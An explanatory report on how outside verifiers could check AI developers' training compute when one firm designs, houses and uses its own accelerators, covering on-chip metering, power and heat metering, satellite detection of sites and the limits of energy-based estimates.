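# Data-center monitoring as a substitute for chip-level metering when one firm runs the whole AI fleet

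## What an outside verifier needs to know, and why a self-operated fleet is a special case

AI developers train and run their models in data centers that hold thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, while inference runs the model to produce output. Both consist of arithmetic steps called operations, or FLOP, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total operations. Compute verification means checking from outside what a developer says about how much computation it did and for what purpose. The operator is the firm that runs the data centers, and the verifier is the body that does the checking, which might be a regulator, a foreign government or a treaty organization.

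Several laws use the number of operations in a training run to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", with extra duties for its developer, once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 also uses 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on runs above 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Run size gives regulators a number to work with, but it is a crude stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls it only "sometimes a proxy" for risk. Under all of these rules, the figure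 initially comes from the developer.

A verifier that doesn't want to rely on the developer's word alone can use meters inside the chips or monitor the data centers. Chip-level metering works best when the chips come from a company other than the one using them. But Google designs its TPUs, houses them and trains its own models on them. Much of its hardware is therefore a self-operated fleet, meaning accelerators that one firm owns, houses and uses for its own AI work.

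### Six goals

The question "How much computation, and for what?" covers several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful breakdown, starting from declared work, which is the computation the operator tells the verifier it ran. Subgoal 1 is to check that the operator did the work it declared (1.A) and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require (1.B). Subgoal 2 is to check that known computing clusters did no large undeclared work (2.A) and that no large undeclared clusters exist (2.B). If all four checks succeed, they rule out large-scale violations.

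Those subgoals follow the structure of a declaration. Sensors measure physical quantities, and a power meter that works well for one quantity can be useless for another, so it helps to divide the problem by quantity as well.

| Goal | What the verifier wants to establish | Subgoal it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How many accelerators a site can run | Groundwork for 2.A |
| Completeness | That there are no hidden sites or supplies | 2.B |
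| Total computation | How many operations the fleet performed, and whether declared work accounts for them | 2.A |
| Kind of work | Whether the chips were doing training or inference | 1.A, with help for 2.A |
| Size of a single training run | Whether one run crossed a threshold | 1.A and 2.A together |
| Content | Which model, which data, which safety tests | 1.A and 1.B |

Capacity is not a separate subgoal, but total computation is hard to determine without it. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the data center keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier tests the register, partly by re-execution, which means running a sample of the declared work again on trusted hardware to check the stated result and amount of computation. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This remainder is the chips' total available hours minus the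 hours accounted for, so an error in the number of chips directly affects it.

The size of a single run is the goal closest to the legal thresholds, but it is difficult to determine because it depends on most of the other goals. A verifier can know a campus's monthly total exactly and still not know whether it went into one model or twenty. A run can also spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that distributed training would let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, in which case a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

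Verifying content is a different sort of problem because many of the rules that Baker and colleagues consider, such as regular testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, have little to do with operation counts. A verifier could meet every other goal and learn nothing about whether the tests took place.

How much does one weak spot matter? A great deal, on their account. An operator set on a violation will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. (They note an exception: small violations under several subgoals can add up to a large one.)

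### What a meter inside the chip would record

On-chip metering uses circuits or firmware inside a chip to count or log the chip's work. The design that Baker and colleagues outline relies on secure boot, which many chips already have in some form. At startup, the chip runs its firmware and operating system only if they carry an approved signature. That software controls what the chip does afterwards, so it can log every workload. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that the operator cannot read or overwrite, and uses it to sign the log.

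The output is a workload certificate, which might attest that a given model was produced from given code and training data, or that a given model generated a given piece of text. If secure boot is permanent, the operator cannot skip a certificate or delete one unnoticed, so the set of certificates also provides evidence about undeclared work. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let the verifier test a model without seeing its parameters or revealing the tests to the operator. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

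In principle, this would be very good evidence of total computation, kind of work, run size and content on every chip that carries the feature, but it would not reveal a hidden site. For that, Baker and colleagues turn to a more drastic measure, a tamper-proof chip that will not run non-compliant work.

In practice, the hardware is not ready. Baker and colleagues describe the track record of such security features as mixed at best, and cite cases in which lone researchers on small budgets defeated leading firms' protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Manufacturers generally cannot fix a flaw in the silicon after the chip ships. Replacing 4 million accelerators, roughly the number NVIDIA shipped for data centers in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

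### When the operator designs the chip

All of that applies to any chip. If the firm designed the chip itself, a verifier who trusts the chip's signature is also trusting the firm being verified, and better engineering alone does not remove that problem.

When an operator buys its accelerators from NVIDIA, a signed log is in effect a statement by NVIDIA's firmware about the operator's work, because in typical implementations of secure boot the hardware vendor approves the firmware. To get a false log past the verifier, the operator would have to defeat the chip's security or get the vendor's help. An operator that is also the vendor designs the counting circuits, writes and approves the firmware, and holds the keys. Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weak point in chips that attest to their own location, since anyone who extracts it can fake the attestation. A firm that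 supplies its own chips already has the key, so its signature on a log shows only that the firm vouches for the log, which it already did by filing its declaration.

Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for on-chip verification. They mainly have US–Chinese agreements in mind, but their reasoning also applies to a regulator and a single company.

The meter is less valuable in this case, but it still has some value. Baker and colleagues suggest that the power to approve firmware could pass from the vendor to the verifier. They also want a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches a disclosed design, which they list as an open research problem. Either measure would restore some of the missing independence, but would expose the operator's most closely held engineering to outsiders. An on-chip log also still protects the operator against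 its own rogue employees.

### Evidence from outside the chip

The alternative to chip-level metering is facility-level evidence, which consists of measurements and records of electricity, heat, network traffic and usage taken outside the chips. A meter on a power feed works the same way regardless of who designed the chips it supplies.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient alone. The first is on-chip features. The second is network taps, which log a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers so that an analyst can compare it with the declared work. The third combines re-execution with analog sensors that record quantities such as power draw and temperature. Engineers could fit versions of the second and third layers to existing accelerators, which is a large advantage over replacing the chips. The other three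 layers depend on people and consist of whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Satellite images and public information supplement the six layers.

The personnel layers need the least new technology, but their strength depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. A self-operated fleet is probably a harder case here too, since everyone who knows may work for the same firm. Baker and colleagues expect that an operator could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

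Their third layer also places sensors close to the chips. Much facility-level evidence comes from further away, from a substation or a cooling plant, where measurement is cheaper but coarser. At that distance, the verifier has to infer the computation from its side effects, an inference that on-chip metering avoids. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that power draw constrains covert compute "only weakly" when it is the sole evidence, and recommends reading it alongside other channels.

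Usage records, the logs and bills that cloud companies already keep, are not one of the six layers. The argument for using them comes from work on cloud regulation and depends heavily on who owns what.

### Rented clouds and self-operated fleets

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that firms renting out computing power act as intermediaries between regulators and the AI developers who are their customers, much as banks help police money laundering. These providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a large workload is training or inference and to work out how much computation it used. Showing what data went into a model, or whether a particular safety test took place, would require access to the customer's code and data.

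Such records are useful because two firms with opposed interests have to agree on them. The provider wants payment for every accelerator-hour (one accelerator allocated for one hour, the usual billing unit), and the customer does not want to pay for hours it never received. An invoice that both accept is therefore decent evidence even before a verifier checks it, and a false one would require both companies to collude. They might do so, because some developers and cloud companies are close partners, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge.

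When a firm runs its own fleet, it has no outside customer whose bills could be checked against its records. Its scheduling software allocates accelerators to its own researchers, and any charge is a transfer within the firm. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its usage internal. That closes a legal loophole, but a verifier still has no independent party to confirm the firm's account of its usage.

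Google is the clearest example. In *Who owns the world's compute?*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and that its own TPUs provide about three quarters of that. These estimates imply that the TPUs Google holds provide nearly a fifth of the total. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on NVIDIA. Epoch AI ranked Google as the largest single holder at the end of 2025, though its count excludes the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

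Google keeps most of its TPUs but rents many of them out, according to Ghoshal's (2026) report on its July earnings call, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said on the call that the first priority was what Google needs to compete in developing the most advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including the labs within Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Ownership figures therefore overstate how much hardware Google uses for its own models.

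Google also began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by October Google's cloud business had more than 100 significant TPU customers and an agreement to supply systems through the infrastructure firm Crux AI. Oracle will offer TPUs on its cloud from 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta already serves AI models on them. OpenAI also intends to buy some, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), though that report relies on one unnamed source and the terms were not final.

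These deals change who can contradict whom.

| Arrangement | Designs the chip | Runs the data center | Uses the chip | Who could contradict the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's models on TPUs | Google | Google | Google | None of the three roles |
| Google's models on NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA | Google | Google | NVIDIA, as chip designer |
| A cloud customer on TPUs | Google | Google | Customer | Google, as designer and landlord |
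| TPUs in a customer's own data center | Google | Customer | Customer | Google, as chip designer |

In the bottom row, a TPU that Meta runs for its own models comes from an outside vendor, so a signed on-chip log would be Google's statement about Meta's work, whereas the same log from an identical chip on a Google campus would be Google's statement about itself. OpenAI is moving toward the top row in one respect, because it plans to start using Jalapeno, an in-house chip it developed with Broadcom.

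Anthropic is near the opposite end. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, attributed roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs. A verifier could compare Anthropic's own figures with contracts held by chip designers, landlords and power suppliers. That may change, since Anthropic's stock-market filing also includes plans for its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). By July 2026, Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, which Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn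 of other people's rent*, described as its way of selling TPUs.

A single campus can contain both accelerators that Google rents to cloud customers and accelerators that it uses itself. If Google attributed some of its own accelerator-hours to customers, their bills would not match its report. A verifier can therefore cross-check the rented part of a site, and the main difficulty is verifying the part that Google uses itself.

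### An example campus

Suppose a campus has 100,000 accelerators, each drawing 1 kW including its share of the server around it. The IT load, the electrical power that reaches the computing equipment, is then 100 MW. The campus also needs power for cooling and to cover conversion losses. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. With a PUE of 1.10, the campus draws 110 MW from its supply.

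Suppose each accelerator performs at most 10^15 operations per second. The campus's 10^5 accelerators can then perform at most 10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in thirty days (2.592 million seconds).

Chips perform below their peak in real work because they wait for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of peak performance that the hardware achieves. At 40% utilization, the campus performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on every accelerator at the site. The run uses about 69 million accelerator-hours.

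An operator need not use the whole site, and a smaller share for longer gives the same total:

| Training run | Whole campus | Share of campus over 90 days | Share of campus over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29 days | 32% | 7.9% |
| 10^25 operations | 2.9 days | 3.2% | 0.8% |

A training run at the California and New York threshold, completed in three months, occupies a third of the campus, which even a rough measurement should detect. A run at the EU threshold spread over a year needs only about 800 of the 100,000 accelerators. To rule out that run by subtraction alone, a verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the site's work.

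## Electricity in and heat out: measuring a site's capacity and finding unmetered supply

The example campus draws 110 MW from its supply, and nearly all of that energy leaves as heat. A verifier can measure both flows without opening a server. Each measurement puts an upper limit on how many accelerators can be running, though it doesn't show what they are computing. The limit holds only if the verifier has found every supply and every site, which is harder than measuring the flows.

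### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity enters a campus at the grid connection, where the utility's meter records what the site buys. The meter misses the output of on-site generators, which connect behind it. A substation lowers the voltage, and switchboards divide the supply among the halls. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with its own converters, briefly carries the load if the grid fails. Row panels then feed the racks. Inside each rack, power supplies turn alternating current into direct current, and small regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to the level the chip uses.

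Every stage of power delivery turns some energy into heat. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the losses at 2–3% of imported energy in distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators. A meter near the grid therefore reads higher than the combined total of the meters near the chips, even if every meter is perfectly accurate.

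Meta has published an unusually detailed account of such metering at a working AI site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. It has five buildings with four halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards rated at around 3 MW each, so there are roughly 1,400 GPUs per switchboard. Below the switchboards, a row panel can carry up to 197.5 kW, enough for about four racks of 36 GPUs.

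| Measuring point | What one reading covers | How often it reports | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | All purchased power | Commonly every 15 minutes or every hour | Billing grade; the example below assumes a 2% error |
| Generator meter | Power made on site | Varies with the installation | Useless for a generator nobody has declared |
| Main switchboard | About 3 MW, including cooling | Every second in Meta's power-control software | Should match the panels below it plus cooling and losses |
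| Row panel | About four racks | Every second in the same software | Meta's reference for correcting rack readings |
| Rack power supply | One rack | Every few seconds | Reads too high |
| Accelerator | One chip | Every 0.1 seconds in one set of tests | About ±5% |

The rack readings are the easiest to collect across a whole fleet. A metering circuit in each power supply samples voltage and current and passes on a value every 100 milliseconds. A processor averages the values over one second, and the monitoring system logs that average every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues compared the logs with two better instruments, an oscilloscope wired to a rack's input and the sensors on the row panels. The power supplies consistently read higher than both. The likely reasons are differences in averaging and a deliberate safety margin, because a reading that is too low could let the operator overload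 a circuit. Meta now takes the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matches the panel sensors.

For Meta this is a calibration problem, but the direction of the error matters to a verifier. If an operator declares its racks and adds up their readings, the total exceeds the true load. Undeclared equipment on the same panel could then use some of the difference without causing a visible discrepancy. A hypothetical 3% overstatement would leave a gap of 3 MW on the example campus, enough to power 3,000 accelerators. It seems safer to take the total from the panel sensor and use the rack readings only to divide it among the racks.

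The accelerator, at the end of the electrical path, reports its own power draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA documentation that suggests an error of ±5% for its GPUs. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel over 100,000 chips, but a shared bias would not. The equivalent reading on one of Google's own TPUs would have the same weakness as any other on-chip log from a self-operated fleet, which is that the operator controls it. A panel sensor avoids that weakness if someone other than the operator looks after it.

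### What the energy balance limits

Energy that enters a site has to go somewhere, so at any moment:

grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge = IT load + cooling + losses

The verifier meters the left side. From the right side it wants the IT load, which is usually estimated from PUE. Mughees and colleagues stress that both energies in the PUE ratio must cover the same period and have explicit measurement boundaries. Overhead is a fraction 1 − 1/PUE of the site's energy. At the example campus, with a PUE of 1.10, that is 9.1%, or 10 MW out of 110 MW.

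The limit on running accelerators follows in two divisions:

number running ≤ (total supply ÷ PUE) ÷ power per accelerator = (110 MW ÷ 1.10) ÷ 1 kW = 100,000

Now suppose the supply meter is wrong by 2%. That is 2.2 MW at the grid connection and 2 MW of IT load, or about 2,000 accelerators, more than twice the 800 or so that a year-long run at the EU threshold would need. (How many operations fit in such a margin is a separate calculation, since it depends on how efficiently the chips turn energy into arithmetic.)

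The PUE estimate may introduce more error than the meter. If the true PUE is 1.10 and the verifier uses 1.15, it infers an IT load of 95.7 MW and misses 4,300 accelerators. PUE changes with the weather, so an operator's published average is a poor substitute for a measurement. At Meta's site, cooling demand rose in summer and for short intervals exceeded what the planners had allowed for. PUE varies even more between operators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an average of 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025, compared with the 1.44 that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports for data centers of 30 MW or more.

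Losses in the rack power supplies and chip regulators occur inside the IT equipment, so PUE counts them as IT load. At the ranges above, only about 83 to 88 MW of the campus's 100 MW remains after both stages. A verifier who subtracts these losses to calculate the IT load, then uses a per-accelerator figure that already includes them, counts them twice.

Metering the row panels avoids PUE because the panels feed the racks directly. But a site like Meta's would need several hundred panel meters, whereas the utility needs only a few meters.

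Power per accelerator is the most uncertain term of all. When Meta planned its site, it calculated how many chips the same 150 MW could support under different choices:

| Chip and power limit | Accelerators supported | Site power per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 at 700 W | 108,000 | 1.39 kW |
| GB200 at 960 W | 86,000 | 1.74 kW |
| GB200 at 1,200 W | 74,000 | 2.03 kW |

The last two rows concern the same chip. Operators can cap the power of a GB200 in software. Ardestani and colleagues project that lowering the cap from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduces power by 16.7% and performance by 5%. Meta first chose 960 W and raised the limit to 1,020 W after testing. A verifier who knew the site's power exactly but not the chip or its setting could be wrong about the number of accelerators by nearly half.

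For a self-operated fleet, the power rating comes from the firm under inspection. To convert a site's power into a number of chips, Epoch AI, an outside analyst, multiplies each chip's rated power by an allowance for the rest of the server and the network. For NVIDIA chips, it calculates part of that allowance from data sheets. For other chips, including TPUs, it uses a factor of 1.74 taken from an NVIDIA server. A verifier with access could get a better figure by putting a few of Google's racks on a trusted meter and running them at full load.

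A site's capacity also differs from its use. A power reading gives a lower bound on capacity, since the site can run at least as much equipment as it has already run. The ratings of its transformers, switchboards and cooling plant give an upper bound. Usable capacity at real sites is somewhat below that upper bound. At Meta's sites, uneven rack placement left 5–10% of the power capacity unusable by any accelerator.

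The remaining supply terms are batteries and generators. Batteries matter from minute to minute, and can smooth the swings that some monitoring methods look for, but they cancel out over a month because they have to recharge from the same supply. Generators add to the total supply, and the utility meter doesn't record their output. On 10 July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia prompted data centers with about 1.5 GW of load to switch to their own backup systems. A similar fault in July 2026 took more than 3 GW off the grid, according to Mughees and colleagues. On those days, utility meters showed demand collapsing while the equipment behind them could keep running, so they were a poor guide to the load even though nobody was hiding anything.

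In future, the utility's meter may be a poor guide on ordinary days. Developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to build and run their own off-grid power plants, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). The utility would have no meter to read at such a campus. A verifier could still calculate the energy balance, but only by metering every generator or the gas that feeds them.

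### Heat as an independent check

Computing stores almost no energy and does no lasting mechanical work, so practically every watt that enters a server comes out as heat. The cooling system has to remove that heat whether the electricity came from the grid, a declared generator or an undeclared cable, so the heat removed is a useful second measure of the site's power use.

For a site that cools its equipment with water, the heat removed each second is:

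heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

The specific heat of water is about 4.19 kJ per kilogram per kelvin. If the water warms by 10 K as it passes through the halls, removing 100 MW takes 100,000 ÷ (4.19 × 10), or about 2,400 kg of water a second. The verifier needs a flow meter and two thermometers to measure the heat removed. Another 5,000 accelerators running on an unmetered supply would add 5 MW of heat. At the same flow, the temperature rise would increase from 10 K to 10.5 K.

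Half a kelvin is measurable, but not by a wide margin. An error of 0.2 K in the temperature difference puts the heat measurement off by 2%, as much as the assumed error of the power meter, and the flow meter adds its own error. Measuring heat is useful even though it is no more precise than measuring electricity, because its errors have different causes. An operator's figures would have to agree with two unrelated sets of instruments.

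A flow measurement is much less informative without temperature measurements. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating cooling capacity from aerial images on a building at Google's Omaha data center. The building's seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, implied a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which standard industry conversions convert to almost the same capacity. This agreement supports the estimate, but the conversion assumes a temperature rise of about 5.5 K. The same flow at a rise of 10 K would carry roughly 380 MW.

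Many sites get rid of heat by evaporating water, so their water use is another record of their load. Evaporating one kilogram absorbs about 2.45 MJ, so removing 100 MW entirely by evaporation takes about 41 kg a second, or roughly 3,500 cubic meters a day. A water bill far above what the declared load requires would need an explanation. A low bill is only weak evidence of a low load, because many sites cool with dry air for part or all of the year.

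How easily a site's heat output can be measured depends on its cooling design. At Meta's site, liquid cools the GPUs, but equipment beside the racks passes the heat to the air of the hall. The building supplies no chilled water, so there is no central water loop to meter. Carrying 100 MW in air with a 10 K temperature rise means moving around 8,000 cubic meters a second through many openings, which is much harder to measure than water flowing through a pipe.

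A verifier also can't use heat to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Power draw varies over short periods during training. Mughees and colleagues give communication periods of roughly 25–50 milliseconds, along with pauses in which a site's power can fall toward a floor of 20–25% within seconds. The cooling system blurs these changes. Suppose the campus's loop holds 1,000 cubic meters of water, which takes about seven minutes to complete a circuit at 2,400 kg a second. If half of the accelerators paused for one second, the water would receive 50 MJ less heat and, once mixed, would be cooler by about 0.01 K. Metal, air and concrete delay and flatten the signal further. Over a day the heat still adds up to the right total, which is what a capacity check needs.

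### Finding sites from above

A verifier can meter only the sites it knows about. Completeness, the check for hidden sites and supplies, needs evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's list. Large AI data centers are conspicuous, and Epoch AI distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. In one case, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, found freshly cleared land there on satellite images, and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana.

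Once it has located a site, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, uses the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and works back to IT power. The estimate can be badly wrong if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated an implausible 1.5 GW for one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Air-quality permits help catch such mistakes because they list the number and size of the backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak load, though it increasingly falls short at the largest new sites.

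Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis, run by Elon Musk's xAI, with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, with 824 MW. These figures are estimates of capacity, not use. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the example campus, an estimate of 100 MW would therefore imply a range of 71 to 140 MW, an uncertainty of tens of thousands of accelerators. Epoch AI also revises its estimates as evidence comes in. In November, according to its *AI data centers updates*, it lowered its estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from 184 to 170 MW and cut its count of the site's main chip by more than a tenth.

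The method works when a firm runs its own fleet because it needs nothing from the operator. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power at that site and a mix of four TPU models, all owned by Google. It names Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative".

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map, the best public one, covered 46% of all deployed AI computing capacity. The 90% confidence interval ran from 30% to 79%, which shows that nobody outside the industry is sure what the total is. The map lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the 46% is not a detection rate. A government with its own satellites and a legal right to utility records should do better.

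The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what ordinary optical images can show about two sites. One was a 100 MW data center that Khazna planned to build in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Either way, the images showed progress better than the press releases, which first gave a target of operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later a target of December 2026 for the first phase.

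According to the study, optical imagery is good for tracking construction but poor for tracking activity, because a finished data center looks much the same whether it is busy or idle. Analysts also probably cannot find data centers without a lead, according to the study. Epoch AI's Madison County discovery fits that view, since a news report had already named the county. Thermal imagery is the obvious next step. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve heat down to 3.5 meters, which by the study's assessment should make warm roofs, chillers and substations visible.

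### The turbines that power Colossus

The second site in the study was xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Together with its successor, Colossus 2, it is the best-documented case of power supply that official records missed. In 2024 the company was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first site, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. An image from October 2025 shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines regulators had approved by then.

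Colossus 2 repeated the pattern on a larger scale. The data center is in Memphis, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that the company installed portable turbines because the grid could not deliver enough power in time. Mississippi had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled otherwise in January 2026. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reports that nearly two weeks later, a drone with a thermal camera found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running. The thermal images showed which turbines were on, which ordinary photographs would not have shown.

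In January, xAI acknowledged 27 unpermitted turbines. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that in July Reuters found 59 in correspondence between regulators and the company's representatives. According to Gaffney, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 turbines at the Southaven site by that month, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW.

Whether any of this broke the law is still open. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that permits were a matter for Mississippi, which had decided none was required (ABC News, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, 2026). *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that a judge rejected the request on 19 October without ruling on the permits themselves.

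For verification, the size of the gap matters more than the permits. The 27 acknowledged turbines could produce at most 495 MW, according to Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. The regulators' figure for July is 3.6 times as large, but the number of turbines was only 2.6 times as large, so the later turbines must be bigger on average. A verifier therefore needs the turbines' ratings as well as their number, and preferably their output, since some may be spares.

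Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 is 946 MW, which is nearly twice what 27 turbines can supply, even before counting cooling. A verifier who had only the January list and this estimate would have known that power was also coming from somewhere else. Finding the source would have meant looking in another state, because most of the supply was not on the data center's grounds.

Grid records were not much help. On 29 November Musk announced a connection that would bring almost 1 GW more from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that serves the region. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the utility had not stated any amount and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. The utility presumably knows how much power it delivers, but outsiders do not, and whether a verifier would know depends on reporting rules.

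### What imagery misses

The gas turbines at Colossus were easy to detect because they were loud, hot and smelly, they needed permits under most readings of the law, and neighbors complained about them. A small site has few of these features. Epoch AI says that data centers under 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The example campus is right at that threshold. At the same power per chip, the groups of 5,000 chips that worry Scher and Thiergart would need only about 5 MW each, which an existing office or industrial building might be able to supply.

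The capacity of some large buildings is also hard to estimate from outside. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover that design, although Epoch expects the design to become less practical as racks draw more power. In shared buildings and industrial parks, a substation next to a data hall may serve a different customer. When several firms rent space in one building, an image of the roof can't show how much power each firm uses.

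Optical imagery would not show an underground hall itself. The hall would still need a power supply and a way to release its heat, so thermal images and utility records might reveal it, but the chance would be small if the heat went into a river or mixed with a factory's. Finding such a site would probably depend on the personnel layers that Baker and colleagues describe.

A verifier could also count chips as they leave the factory and subtract those it has located. Epoch AI already calculates its coverage figure this way, by comparing the sites on its map with estimates of total chip sales. NVIDIA and its buyers both keep records of their transactions, but for the TPUs that Google keeps, a verifier would need records from the companies that manufacture them.

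## How much hidden computation an energy reading leaves possible

Suppose the verifier has found and metered every power supply on the example campus. Over thirty days, the computing equipment draws 100 MW for 2.592 million seconds, which is about 2.6 × 10^14 joules. At 40% utilization it performs about 10^26 operations, so each one uses an average of about 2.5 picojoules (pJ, or 10^-12 joules). The energy per operation varies widely, and the operator controls most of what it depends on, so the verifier can't reliably calculate the number of operations by dividing the energy reading by 2.5 pJ.

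### What one operation costs

Number format has the largest effect on how much energy an operation uses. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and arithmetic on shorter numbers switches fewer transistors. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham measured the energy an NVIDIA A100 uses for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. With other conditions fixed, 32-bit floating point used the most energy per operation, 13.5 times as much as 8-bit integers, which used the least.

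An operator can sometimes get the same result using a different number format. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports a method for NVIDIA's GB200 that replaces one 32-bit matrix multiplication with nine 16-bit ones. For larger matrices, the method was about 40% more power-efficient on average, so it used nearly 30% less energy while performing roughly nine times as many operations.

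Energy use also depends on the data. Transistors use energy when they switch, so multiplying zeros takes little. On the A100, changing only the numbers in the matrices changed energy use by a factor of 1.88. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had already reported power differences of up to 67% on the same chip, with the same algorithm and matrix size.

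Fetching data from memory also uses energy. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation on NVIDIA's H100 and 11.68 pJ for each bit that the chip fetches from its main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about as much energy as 360 operations. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so each fetch serves many operations, and in the A100 tests the location of the data changed the energy per operation by only 4%. Other workloads reuse data much less. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared training and inference runs on A100s whose durations were within 10% of each other, and found that the energy per chip differed by a factor of up to 6.6.

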